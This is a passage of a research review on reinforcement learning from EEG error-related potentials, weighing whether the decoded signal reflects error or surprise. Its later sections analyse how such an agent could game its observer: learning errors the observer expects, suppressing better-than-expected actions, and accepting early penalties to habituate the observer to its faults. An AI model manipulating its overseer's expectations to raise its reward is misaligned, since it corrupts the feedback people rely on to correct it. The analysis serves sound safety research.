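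Low accuracy is less of a problem than this ambiguity. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues cite the view that a decoder only has to beat chance, provided the machine already behaves acceptably at the start. The arithmetic supports this when the decoder's mistakes are random. If the decoder is right with probability *q* and the reward is +1 or −1, the average reward is 2*q* − 1 for a correct action and 1 − 2*q* for a wrong one. At 73.5 per cent accuracy, these averages are +0.47 and −0.47. The average reward is weaker but has the right sign, and repetition averages out the noise. But if the decoder responds to surprise rather than error, its mistakes are systematic. It gives a familiar error the wrong reward every time, so repetition reinforces the error.

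### Agents that learned from people watching live

Chavarriaga and colleagues were the first to try using ErrPs to prevent future errors rather than undo the last one. Three people watched a cursor that moved the wrong way 20 per cent of the time, and the decoder classified 76 per cent of the moves correctly. The learning algorithm ran afterwards, on the recordings, and found the right rule in about 40 trials.

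Later systems, including the robot arm described at the beginning, learned while the person was present. In the gesture experiment by Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, people made one of three hand gestures, and a robot arm had to learn which movement each gesture stood for. Roset and colleagues had a healthy volunteer and a patient with a spinal cord injury try to open or close a hand, while a device learned to tell from their brain activity which they intended. Schiatti and colleagues taught a robot to find its way across a grid. In a guessing game by Ehrlich and Cheng, a robot chose one of three objects, and the person had to guess which one from the robot's gaze. The figures come from Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, and a dash marks a figure they do not give.

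| System | People | Errors during calibration | Decoder accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iturrate and colleagues: cursor and robot arms | 12 | 20% | About 73.5% | 12 to 13 targets reached per run; random movement would reach about 2 |
| Kim, Kirchner and colleagues: gestures | At least 7 | – | About 90% | About 5 wrong responses in 60 actions with the real arm |
| Roset and colleagues: hand movements | 2 | 50% | 68.8% and 64.2% | Device rose from chance to nearly the decoder's accuracy |
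| Schiatti and colleagues: robot on a grid | 8 | – | About 60% | 60 to 80% of steps correct when finding the target |
| Ehrlich and Cheng: guessing game | 13 | – | 81.8% | Correct guesses rose from chance to as much as 70 to 90% |

These results show that agents can learn from a live observer's brain responses. They are much less informative about why the signal worked, because Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe no attempt in any of these experiments to control what the observer expected. In most of them, the correct action was also the one that a person who knew the goal would have predicted, so the agent could have learned from a decoder that detected either surprise or error.

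Some details of Iturrate and colleagues' experiment count against the most extreme surprise account, in which the decoder responds only to surprise. The cursor started with a random policy and could only move left or right, so about half of its first moves were wrong. If the decoder had responded only to surprise, and people had expected about half of those moves to be wrong, the factor multiplying *w*ₛ would have been close to zero and the cursor would have had almost nothing to learn from. But it did better than chance after about ten moves. The decoder may have responded to error itself. Or people may have kept expecting correct moves, because 80 per cent of moves had been correct in the calibration they had just finished, and ten moves may have been too few to change that expectation.

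Roset and colleagues' calibration supports the same conclusion. With 50 per cent errors, the surprise term should vanish, yet their decoder still beat chance. But someone who has just tried to open a hand probably expects it to open, so the errors may still have been surprising, as with the cursor that moved against half of its commands.

The imbalance was even greater in an early experiment by Iturrate and colleagues, in which two people watched a virtual robot reach for one of five positions. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list its error rate as 80 per cent. If the response reflected only surprise and people expected errors at that rate, the error-minus-correct curve should have turned upside down. Instead, it had a positive peak at 300 milliseconds and a negative one at 400, the same order as in the later arm experiment with 20 per cent errors. Two people are far too few to settle anything,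 but the result is a hint that *w*ₑ is not zero.

In the guessing game, by contrast, a response to surprise would have been good feedback, because the robot's job was to make its choice easy to guess. The robot ended up either looking mostly at the object it had chosen or glancing back and forth between that object and the person. Some pairs of robot and person failed to adapt to each other even though the decoder was more than 75 per cent accurate. Ehrlich and Cheng suggest that the person's attention or motivation, or the experimental set-up, may have been responsible.

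The kinds of mistakes a decoder makes also affect what an agent learns. In the gesture experiment, the arm received a positive reward only if the classifier found no error in either of two overlapping windows, which made positive rewards more reliable. Errors that the decoder missed harmed learning more than its false alarms did. The experimenters also gave the arm up to three correct pairs of gesture and movement before it started, so it did not learn everything from the brain's responses.

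A decoder can even do without planted errors. Iturrate and colleagues had eight people watch a cursor on a grid of 25 squares and choose a target that was hidden from the program. The program treated each square as a possible target and favoured the one that best explained the brain signals, assuming that moves towards the target would not evoke an ErrP. The cursor reached an average of 6.9 correct targets per person, compared with 4.0 after ordinary calibration, but it also reached 1.5 wrong ones, compared with 0.1. The ambiguity between error and surprise remains, because the method needs moves towards and away from the target to evoke different responses but works equally well whichever causes the difference.

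Longer tasks need more feedback than a person can provide, so some researchers train a second program to predict what the decoder would report. Akinola and colleagues used such a predictor to guide a simulated robot's early exploration, then let the robot learn from the task's own reward. Seven people took part, but the results cover only the five whose brain signals they could decode well enough. Luo and colleagues trained a predictor for four harder simulated tasks, with 12 people and a decoder that was 70 per cent accurate. In every task and for every person, their agents did worse than agents trained on explicit human judgements or on computer-generated ones.

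### Judgements collected before the agent learns

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) wanted to avoid keeping a person in an electrode cap throughout training. Five volunteers watched a program play three simple games on a grid: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg, and getting through a maze. The program acted every 1.5 seconds.

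The measure of decoding was the area under the curve, the probability that the decoder ranks a random error recording above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the averages were 0.77 for the cursor, 0.83 for the egg and 0.89 for the maze. A decoder trained on the egg game still scored 0.81 on the maze, so engineers may not need to plant errors in the task they want the agent to learn. This does not show that the decoder had found a general signal of error, because a response to surprise would carry over just as well.

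Xu and colleagues tried two ways of teaching the agent. In the first, they penalised the agent whenever its latest move evoked an ErrP, and it needed about 2,070 judgements on average to master the maze. At one move every 1.5 seconds, that would take more than 50 minutes, but each volunteer spent less than 15 minutes on a game. The training must therefore have reused some recordings, so it does not show how an observer would have reacted to the agent as it improved.

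In the second and main method, people watched 10 or 20 complete attempts at the maze before the agent started learning. A search program had generated the attempts. The researchers decoded a label for every move and fitted a model of which moves the person seemed to prefer. The model then supplied an extra reward, which they added to the game's own reward with the weight

β(*e*) = 3 e^(−*e*/80)

where *e* is the number of games played so far. The weight starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and to 0.15 after 240. Brain feedback therefore helps mostly at the start, and a bias in the decoder loses its influence over time as long as the game's own reward is right. The agent learned about 2.25 times as fast as without brain feedback and needed roughly 500 judgements per person, 76 per cent fewer than with the first method.

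Participants watched prepared attempts rather than the learning agent, so their expectations depended on those attempts. Xu and colleagues do not give the error rate in those attempts or describe any control for expectancy. They report that the decoder detected 77 per cent of moves into a wrong square and 72 per cent of errors in which the program wrongly stayed put. Nine of the ten most easily detected errors were moves. Mistaken moves may be easier to detect because they are more surprising, more obviously wrong or just more visible, but the decoder's output is not enough to tell which.

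The paper also argues that brain signals are more accurate than button presses. With one move every 1.5 seconds in both cases, online workers who responded to at least half of the moves marked 53 per cent of the wrong ones, while the brain decoder detected 73 per cent. The decoder analysis lists twelve people, although the paper reports recruiting five. The button-pressers were anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the brain signals came from volunteers in a laboratory, so the gap may reflect differences in attention as much as the method of giving feedback. A fair test would need the same volunteers to do both.

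### A robot arm and stored reactions

In 2025, a group at Korea University moved from grids to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. Their first study, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, July 2025), compared three rewards. The sparse reward gave the arm points only for success and penalised collisions. The dense reward also gave it points for staying close to an ideal path. The third combined the sparse reward with a brain-derived reward of 1 − *p*, based on recordings from 12 people. Each person had their own decoder, and most of the decoders were 70 to 90 per cent accurate.

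In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 39 per cent of the time with brain feedback, 54 per cent with the dense reward and never with the sparse one. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis from December, presents the same study and results, so it adds no independent evidence.

In their November paper, Kim, Shin and Jang used a similar task and trained the arm for longer. Their total reward was the sparse reward plus α(0.5 − *p*), and they varied the weight α. The table gives averages, with their spread after the ± sign.

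| Weight of brain feedback | Success rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The averages suggest that some brain feedback helps but too much does harm. Kim, Shin and Jang think a large weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious, which would also explain the few collisions at a weight of 0.5. They suggest this caution could be useful where safety matters, but an arm that rarely completes its task may also collide less simply because it does less.

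The spreads are larger than the averages, and the paper does not report how many runs each row summarises. If the spreads are standard deviations and each row covers five runs, the improvement from 0.22 to 0.37 is only a little over half its standard error, too small to be evidence of a real effect. With 60 runs per row it would be about twice its standard error, which is borderline, and 0.3 was the best of five weights. The claim that small and moderate weights reduced collisions has even less support, since there were more collisions at 0.1 and 0.2 than without brain feedback. Stronger evidence comes from a follow-up at a weight of 0.3, with five runs for each of the 12 people, in which the arm learned faster for nearly everyone.

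The July study tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the best results at 0.7. The two studies used different reward formulas and training lengths, so the same weight may not have the same effect in both, but together they give engineers little guidance on how much brain feedback to use.

A bigger problem is that both studies used stored recordings from an experiment that Ehrlich and Cheng published in 2019, so nobody watched the arm. As Dimova-Edeleva and colleagues describe it, people gave a command, and a cursor or a humanoid robot either obeyed, by moving or looking towards one of three targets, or did not. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list an error rate of 35 per cent for what appears to be the same experiment. At that rate, the two classes would differ by *w*ₑ + 0.89*w*ₛ, so the decoders have the usual ambiguity between error and surprise. Neither paper describes a control for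 expectancy.

The papers do not explain how the program selected which recording to play after each movement of the arm. If it simply played them in order, the reward was unrelated to the arm's movements. If it played an error recording whenever the arm did something wrong, a programmed rule had already identified the error, and the brain recordings only added realistic noise to that rule. The July results would fit the second possibility, since the brain reward performed like a weaker version of the dense reward. Training an agent on the same recordings in shuffled order would show whether the match between movement and recording mattered.

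Either way, the arm could not have learned anyone's preferences about its movements. Kim, Shin and Lee explain the arm's less direct paths by saying that people like a robot to keep its distance from obstacles. That may be true in general, but the volunteers in these recordings had reacted to a cursor and a robot's head and had never seen the obstacles.

These experiments are better understood as tests of whether an algorithm can learn from feedback as noisy as a real decoder's, and apparently it can, at least when the weight is right. They cannot test what happens as an observer gets to know the agent, because the stored reaction to an error stays the same however often the arm repeats it. A person watching the arm for an afternoon would come to expect the mistake.

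## What an agent learns when surprise is penalised

Suppose that someone does watch the arm for an afternoon, and that the arm's reward is minus the decoder's output. In the two-term model, each action then costs the agent

penalty = *w*ₑ × error + *w*ₛ × surprise

The calculations below illustrate what an agent would learn from this penalty and are not published findings. They leave out noise, keep both weights constant, and use *w*ₑ = 1 and *w*ₛ = 0.5 unless stated otherwise, so an error carries the same penalty as two bits of surprise. Nobody has measured these weights for a real decoder. The rough oPe estimate from the arrow experiment would give surprise nearly twice as much weight relative to error.

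### An observer who expects the error

In the simplest case, the observer's expectations stay the same while the agent learns. The labels that Xu and colleagues collected before training come close to this case, because the observers never saw the agent that learned from those labels.

Suppose the observer expects a wrong action with probability *q*_w and the right one with probability *q*_r. The penalties are

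wrong action: *w*ₑ − *w*ₛ log₂ *q*_w

right action: −*w*ₛ log₂ *q*_r

so the wrong action is cheaper when

log₂(*q*_w / *q*_r) > *w*ₑ / *w*ₛ

With the weights above, the right-hand side is 2, so the wrong action gets the lower penalty only if the observer considers it more than four times as likely as the right one. A familiar fault can easily exceed that ratio. If the observer expects the fault with probability 0.9 and the right action with probability 0.1, the penalty is 1.08 for the fault and 1.66 for the right action. In this failure, called predictable error, the agent learns to make the error its observer expects. With the weights from the arrow experiment, the observer would only have to consider the fault about twice as likely as the right action.

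A decoder that applies a threshold can make this worse. Suppose errors had a probability of 0.2 during calibration, and the engineer set the threshold at 1.16, halfway between the average outputs for errors (2.16) and correct actions (0.16). The familiar fault, at 1.08, is then classified as "no error" and earns +1, while the right action earns −1. Even when the observer is certain that the fault is coming, the output is 1, still below the threshold, so the agent earns +1 for a fault that the observer recognises. Noise in real recordings would make the rewards less consistent, but they would still favour the fault on average.

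Fixed expectations are a problem only if the observer expects bad behaviour. If the observer expects the right action with probability 0.9, surprise adds 1.66 to the penalty for an error and only 0.08 to the penalty for the right action. The agent would then learn the task even if *w*ₑ were zero.

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to avoid surprise by rewarding it for reaching states that were probable given the states it had already seen. When they filled the agent's record of past states with pictures of a Tetris board in a box or checkerboard pattern, it arranged the pieces to resemble that pattern. An agent that minimises surprise imitates the states on which its expectations are based, which is useful if those states are good examples.

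### Better than anyone expected

An agent can also lose something without making any errors. For example, a person watching a robot carry a cup to a table might expect it to take its usual route with probability 0.75, a wrong turn with probability 0.2, and a faster route they have not thought of with probability 0.05.

| Action | Surprise | Error term | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 0.42 bits | 0 | 0.21 |
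| Wrong turn | 2.32 bits | 1 | 2.16 |
| Unforeseen faster route | 4.32 bits | 0 | 2.16 |

The faster route is penalised exactly as much as the wrong turn, so the agent learns to avoid both. This suppression of good surprises is a separate failure from predictable error, because a stronger response to error does not fix it. Raising *w*ₑ increases the penalty for the wrong turn but leaves the gap between the two correct routes at 1.95. Only a reward from another source, such as points for speed, could close that gap.

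This failure depends on the decoder detecting surprise, which doesn't distinguish outcomes that are better than expected from those that are worse. If the decoder detected Holroyd and Coles's signed prediction error instead, the agent would be rewarded for taking the faster route.

Poole and Lee describe a method called COACH that makes good use of feedback relative to expectations. People who deliberately give an agent feedback tend to praise a good action less once the agent does it regularly, and may criticise an action they used to praise once the agent has found a better one. COACH therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual performance in that situation. The advantage should shrink to zero as a good action becomes routine, so fading feedback is not necessarily a problem for a learning agent, as long as improvements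 produce positive feedback. Unsigned surprise fades in the same way, but penalising it also penalises improvements.

### An observer who learns the error rate

Most people who watch a machine for long enough will revise their expectations. Suppose that the agent makes errors at a rate *p*, and that the observer has learned this rate. An error then has a surprise of −log₂ *p* and a correct action −log₂(1 − *p*). Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average penalty

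*J*(*p*) = *w*ₑ*p* + *w*ₛ*H*(*p*)

where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H* is the entropy, here the observer's average surprise per action. It is zero if the agent is always right or always wrong, because the observer can then predict whether each action will be right. It is highest, at 1 bit, if the agent is right half the time.

| Error rate | Average surprise | Penalty if *w*ₑ = 0 | Penalty if *w*ₑ = 1 |
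|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 | 1.00 |

If the reward penalises only surprise, an agent that is always wrong scores as well as one that is always right. The reward pushes the agent towards consistency, and whether it becomes consistently right or consistently wrong depends on its initial behaviour.

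A response to error breaks the tie, and perfect behaviour now has the lowest penalty of all. But most learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps, so the slope of the penalty matters as well as its lowest point. The slope is

d*J*/d*p* = *w*ₑ + *w*ₛ log₂[(1 − *p*) / *p*]

With *w*ₑ / *w*ₛ = 2, this is zero at an error rate of 80 per cent. An agent below that rate lowers its penalty by making fewer errors, but an agent above it lowers its penalty by making more, and drifts towards being wrong every time. In general, the turning point is where errors are 2^(*w*ₑ/*w*ₛ) times as common as correct actions. It would be an error rate of 94 per cent if an error were penalised as much as four bits of surprise, and about 68 per cent with the weights from the arrow experiment.

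This drift needs no planning, though it might look like a strategy of training the observer to expect errors. Suppose the agent treats the observer's expectation of an error, *q*, as fixed and compares only the immediate penalties of its actions. The penalty for an error minus the penalty for a correct action is *w*ₑ + *w*ₛ log₂[(1 − *q*) / *q*]. If the observer has learned the true error rate, *q* equals *p*, and this difference is the same slope as before.

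The two slopes match because small changes in an accurate expectation have almost no effect on average surprise. If an agent errs 90 per cent of the time and the observer's estimate moves from 0.90 to 0.91, errors become 0.016 bits less surprising and correct actions 0.152 bits more surprising. Weighted by how often each occurs, the changes are 0.014 and 0.015 bits, which nearly cancel. An agent therefore gains nothing at first from shifting its observer's expectations, so an agent that considers only its next reward has the same incentive as one that takes the shift into account.

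### Which probability the observer uses

An agent could have an error rate above 80 per cent without being broken. How likely this is depends on what the observer's brain is predicting, and there is little evidence about what it predicts.

The observer's brain might predict each action separately. A beginner that picks at random from ten actions, of which one is right, is wrong 90 per cent of the time, but the observer has no reason to expect any particular mistake. Every action carries 3.32 bits of surprise, so the penalty is 2.66 for a wrong action and 1.66 for the right one, which pushes the beginner towards the right action. The penalty can still favour a habitual mistake in a situation that the observer recognises, such as a surname that a dictation program has misspelled nine times out of ten. The program may be right almost everywhere else, but for that name the penalty is 1.08 for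 the misspelling and 1.66 for the correct spelling.

If the brain instead keeps a single estimate of how often the machine errs, as the letter experiment by Stites and colleagues tentatively suggests, the results are reversed. The misspelled surname would be easy to correct. If 2 per cent of the program's words are wrong, the penalty is 3.82 for the misspelling and about 0.01 for the correct spelling. But the random beginner would now have trouble learning, because its observer expects an error with a probability of 0.9 and is surprised by the rare correct action.

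In practice, an observer who has just finished calibration may still expect mostly correct actions, as the people watching the cursor perhaps did. While that expectation lasts, surprise increases the penalty for errors. An agent that learns quickly could get past its period of frequent errors before the observer notices how frequent they were.

### Accustoming the observer on purpose

Far-sighted agents face different incentives, because the observer's future expectations depend on the agent's current actions. Suppose the observer starts with some expectation of an error and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new outcome.

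An agent that has fallen into predictable error can benefit from giving more weight to future penalties. If the observer expects an error with a probability of 0.9, the first correct action is penalised by 0.58 more than another error would be. The penalty for correct actions shrinks as the observer gets used to them, and after five in a row the agent has made up the difference. With a discount factor of 0.4, the value used for the robot arm, the later reductions count for too little and the agent does better by continuing to err. With a discount factor of 0.9, it does better by switching to correct actions.

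The same foresight can do harm when the agent gains something from the error. Suppose a wrong action is quicker and adds 1.5 to the agent's total reward for the time saved. If the observer expects errors with a probability of 0.1, the first wrong action brings a penalty of 2.66, for a net loss of 1.16, compared with a loss of 0.08 for the right action. If the agent keeps making the error, the surprise wears off, the penalty falls to 1, and the agent makes a net gain of 0.5 each time. It breaks even on the sixteenth action. Switching permanently to the quick, wrong action is not worthwhile with a discount factor of 0.9, but it is with one of 0.95.

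This is induced habituation, in which the agent accepts a penalty now so that its later faults are penalised less. Here the penalty falls only because the observer comes to expect the faults. Habituation in the strict sense, where repetition itself weakens the response, would give the agent a further reason to persist, because *w*ₑ might shrink too.

An agent could also do this by accident. In this example, a short-sighted agent does better by choosing the wrong action once the observer expects it more than a third of the time. Three wrong actions in a row would be enough to raise the expectation from 0.1 to 0.34. A short-sighted agent would never accept the initial penalties in order to reach that point, but it might reach it through random exploration and then keep choosing the wrong action.

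Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the general form of this problem, where a program can raise its score by changing the people or data it deals with instead of doing its job better. In one of their tests, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward in the current round and raised it in the next. The discount factor was zero, so the agent was supposed to ignore the next round and always defect.

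Ordinary learning methods mostly did so. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This outer process compares scores over many rounds, so it can favour learners that invest in the future even though no single learner is rewarded for doing so. Agents trained this way often cooperated. Q-learning, the method that controlled the robot arm, also failed some of the tests without any outer process.

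These toy problems had the opportunity built in, so they cannot show how often it would arise with a real observer. They do show that a low discount factor is not a guarantee. An engineer runs the same kind of outer process by hand when testing several versions of a robot with the same person and keeping the one that evokes the fewest ErrPs by the end of the week. That version could be the one the person got used to fastest.

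### When the right action keeps changing

So far, the observer could come to expect the right action. In many tasks, though, good behaviour has to look varied to the observer. For example, a robot might sort parcels into bin A or bin B by reading a code that the person watching cannot see. Each bin is right half the time, and a screen shows the person the right one just as the robot moves.

If the robot always sorts correctly, each movement carries 1 bit of surprise, because the person cannot know in advance where the parcel will go. The average penalty is *w*ₛ. If the robot puts every parcel in bin A, its movements carry no surprise and half of them are wrong, so the average penalty is *w*ₑ/2. Ignoring the code is therefore the better policy when

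*w*ₛ > *w*ₑ / 2

With *w*ₑ = 1 and *w*ₛ = 0.5, the two policies tie. More bins make the problem worse, because correct sorting becomes more surprising while the error penalty for always choosing the same bin rises much less. With eight equally likely bins, correct sorting incurs a penalty of 3*w*ₛ and always choosing the same bin incurs 0.875*w*ₑ, so the constant policy has the lower penalty once *w*ₛ exceeds about 0.29*w*ₑ.

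The result also depends on how the robot sorts at the start. With the weights that produce a tie, a robot that already sorts correctly stays correct under small adjustments. But a robot that puts fewer than 20 per cent of its parcels in bin B, and whose only mistakes are leaving B parcels in A, moves towards never using B.

This result counts only surprise about the robot's movement, but the person may also be surprised to learn whether the movement was right. When the robot sorts every parcel correctly, the person learns nothing more after the movement. When it always chooses A, the movement is no surprise, but the screen adds 1 bit per parcel because the person cannot tell beforehand whether A will be correct. Both policies then produce 1 bit of surprise per parcel in total, so the surprise terms cancel and any response to error, however small, makes correct sorting the better policy.

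The outcome depends on which events the decoder's time window captures and which of them the brain treats as predictions. This uncertainty also makes the PRO model hard to test. An experimenter could investigate it by showing the correct bin on the screen one second before the robot moves, at the same moment, or one second after. If the bin is shown first, the person knows which movement to expect and the problem disappears.

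### When the agent knows more than its observer

The 1 bit of surprise in correct sorting is the 1 bit of information that the robot has and the person lacks. More generally, if an observer's expectations are accurate, the average surprise of an agent's actions equals the information those actions carry about things the observer doesn't know, plus any randomness in the agent's choices. A penalty on surprise discourages both. Removing randomness often helps, but an agent that stops acting on its private information loses much of the benefit of having that information.

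Penalising surprise also deprives the observer of information. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang et al., 2022) gives the example of a simulated agent that runs away from a place its neighbour expected it to approach. The neighbour can infer that an opponent it cannot see may be nearby. An agent trained never to surprise its neighbours would not provide that warning.

Suppose an assisted car brakes for a pedestrian whom the person inside has not yet seen, and that the person had given braking a probability of 0.02. The braking carries 5.64 bits of surprise. The person sees no reason for it and may also think it is a mistake, which brings the penalty to 3.82. If the car kept going, the penalty would be about 0.01.

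The error term makes this worse because it depends on what the person believes during the first second. Even a decoder that responded only to perceived error (*w*ₛ = 0) would penalise the braking and not the failure to brake.

### What predictability is good for

People often want machines to be predictable, so a penalty on surprise can be appropriate in some applications. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) reports online and in-person studies suggesting that people coordinate more easily with a robot when they can guess the rest of its plan from the start. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot move more predictably as uncertainty grows, and that it use simple, recognisable fallback behaviour outside tested conditions. Someone standing next to a heavy robot arm has good reason to prefer a predictable movement,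 even if it is slightly slower.

Berseth and colleagues suggest that penalising unusual behaviour might also rule out some loopholes in an agent's reward without anyone having to list them. Designers often fail to write down everything they want, and a strange action is a likely sign that the agent has found such a loophole. The argument is reasonable when the usual behaviour is good. Otherwise, it has the same weakness as the fixed-expectations case.

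In the two-term model, a preference for predictability can also be useful. If two actions are equally good, a small *w*ₛ makes the agent choose the one its observer expects, without doing the task any worse. The penalty does harm when it is large enough to outweigh a real difference in quality, or when the agent has to surprise the observer to tell them something.

Robotics researchers separate this second problem into predictability and legibility. In the notation of *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), a predictable movement has a high *P*(path | goal), meaning that an observer who knows the goal can guess the path. A legible movement has a high *P*(goal | path), meaning that an observer who sees the path can guess the goal. The two can conflict, as when a robot reaches for one of two neighbouring objects, an example described in *Controlling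 Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025). A straight line is the predictable path, but for most of the way it could be heading for either object. A path that curves out early is less efficient but reveals the target sooner.

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people worked with a robot arm and preferred legible movements to predictable ones. In most ErrP experiments, however, the observer already knows the goal. To that observer, a detour that would reveal the goal to a newcomer is just an unexpected movement, so an agent trained on the observer's reactions would learn to go straight. It might then be less useful to someone who does not know its goal.

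Even when an observer knows the goal, a surprising first action can make the rest of a plan easier to predict. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) compares three plans for the same task. The most efficient one leaves several good continuations after its first action, while a second plan starts differently and leaves only one. The third starts with an action that seems irrational, but the rest is as clear as possible once the observer has seen two actions. For example, if a robot's ordinary first move has a probability of 0.8 and leaves two equally likely continuations, the first move carries 0.32 bits of surprise and the continuation carries 1 bit. If an odd first move has a probability of 0.2 and leaves only one continuation, it carries 2.32 bits and the continuation carries none.

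The odd plan is more surprising in total, so the penalty favours the ordinary one. But a person who has to act after the first move, such as by reaching into the robot's workspace, may care mainly about predicting the second. Total surprise is a poor measure of how well that person can coordinate with the robot, because it counts a harmless early surprise as much as a dangerous late one.

*Explicability?* (2018) draws a related distinction between adapting to what a person wants and adapting to what the person expects, and warns that predictable behaviour can harm people when a designer considers it in isolation. Predictability helps people work with a good machine and avoid a bad one, but it does not improve the bad machine's performance.

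### Agents designed to minimise surprise

Several research groups have deliberately penalised surprise without using brain recordings. How their agents behaved gives some idea of what the penalty does, although each group measured surprise against different expectations.

The closest match to the average penalty *J* comes from Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*. Their agents maximise the task reward minus *k* times the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next state. They show that, when the task reward is itself an average over time, this amounts to giving the agent

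*R* + *k* log *P*

after each step, where *R* is the task reward and *P* is the probability of what just happened. Apart from the base of the logarithm, that is the two-term reward with *k* in the place of *w*ₛ. They also prove that some policy without any randomness achieves the lowest possible entropy rate. This fits the result that always right and always wrong are equally unsurprising, since entropy alone cannot tell one fixed habit from another.

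Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, where agents earned reward for keeping up their speed and lost it for collisions. On a crowded motorway, agents with the heaviest penalty (*k* = 1) stopped overtaking and drove about 10 per cent more slowly than agents trained with the same kind of algorithm but no penalty. Their episodes lasted about a fifth longer, presumably because they crashed less often, so their total reward was slightly higher even though they earned less per step.

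At a roundabout, the same objective had nearly the opposite effect. The agents kept a constant high speed to get across as fast as possible, because most of the uncertainty came from the roundabout. Both habits reduce uncertainty, but an instructor would probably approve only of the first. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not claim that predictability is always desirable, and note that it may keep agents from learning the best behaviour.

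Their measure also leaves out how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is, which a human observer would notice. To make learning practical, they compute only the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If each action always had the same effect, an agent that chose its actions by tossing a coin would count as perfectly predictable, even though a person watching would be surprised by half of its choices.

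The agents studied by Ma and colleagues are closer to a watched robot, because they earn reward for doing what their neighbours would predict. Each agent estimates those predictions with its own model of the world, restricted to what both it and the neighbour can see. In a task where three agents had to occupy three places at once, one version of the method raised the average score from 139.1 to 155.9. The standard errors were 13.6 and 5.1, so this difference alone is weak evidence that the method helps. A benefit is still plausible, because if each agent goes where the others expect it, fewer of them end up competing for the same place.

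In games against opponents, Ma and colleagues turned the penalty for surprise into a reward, so agents gained by violating their opponents' expectations. Surprise was useful or harmful depending on whether the observer was an opponent or a teammate, which cannot be determined from the size of the surprise.

The agents of Berseth and colleagues have no observer. Their reward is log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the new state under a model fitted to the agent's own history in the current episode. In Tetris, new pieces keep arriving and an untended board soon fills up, so the agent could keep the board familiar only by clearing rows. It learned to play almost perfectly without being rewarded for its score. Berseth and colleagues warn that the same reward can lead to trivial behaviour in a world where nothing happens unless the agent acts. A quiet laboratory is roughly such a world for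 a robot, and standing still there is very predictable. Only the error term, or some other reward for the task, would encourage it to move.

One of their experiments also shows an agent accepting surprise early to reduce it later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed every time. With an added bonus for exploring, it learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early in the episode and much less afterwards. Induced habituation has the same structure, except that the agent reduces later surprise by changing the observer's expectations instead of reaching a safe room.

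Berseth and colleagues gave that agent an input that a robot trained on ErrPs usually lacks, the current settings of its model of what was familiar. The agent could therefore learn how its actions would change future rewards. The robot arm's controller received only the arm's position, one of thirteen. Without a record of what the volunteer had come to expect, it would have had difficulty learning that an error is penalised less after a run of similar errors. A controller with a memory of its recent actions could work out much of what the observer expects, since those expectations depend on its actions.

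## When gaming can occur, and designs that guard against it

No published experiment appears to show an ErrP-trained agent gaming its observer, that is, raising its reward without behaving better. Achanccaray and colleagues describe no such case in their review of thirteen studies of human-robot collaboration, some of which used robots that learned from a live observer. This is only mildly reassuring, because those robots had little opportunity to game their observers, and the researchers would have had trouble noticing if they had.

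### Why gaming would have stayed hidden

The closest case is the game in which people guessed a robot's chosen object from its gaze (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018, *Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials*). After each guess, a light on the robot's forehead revealed the object. If the decoder detected an ErrP at that moment, the robot became less likely to repeat the head movements it had just made; otherwise, it became more likely to repeat them. Meanwhile, the person was learning what the robot's movements meant.

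Eight runs settled on staring at the chosen object, much as the programmed robot had done during calibration. Seven settled on glancing between the object and the person, which nobody had seen before. Ehrlich and Cheng suggest that people gradually found the glancing useful and so reinforced it. If so, people came to expect a behavior that the robot had found by chance. Gaming needs the same mechanism, but it did no harm here because the aim was for the robot and the person to agree on a readable signal.

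Each run lasted 50 games, or six to eight minutes, and the robot then started again from random movements. Its behaviour was usually still changing at the end of a run. Ehrlich and Cheng consider 50 games too few to show how such a pair would develop over the long term.

| System | Who reacted | Length of training | Role of the brain signal | Other evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm of Iturrate and colleagues | A live observer | 100 moves per run | The whole reward | Known target |
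| Guessing game of Ehrlich and Cheng | A live observer | 50 games per run | The whole reward | Key presses in three of four runs |
| Maze agent of Xu and colleagues, main method | People who watched earlier attempts | Several hundred games | Added to the game's reward, with a falling weight | The game's own reward |
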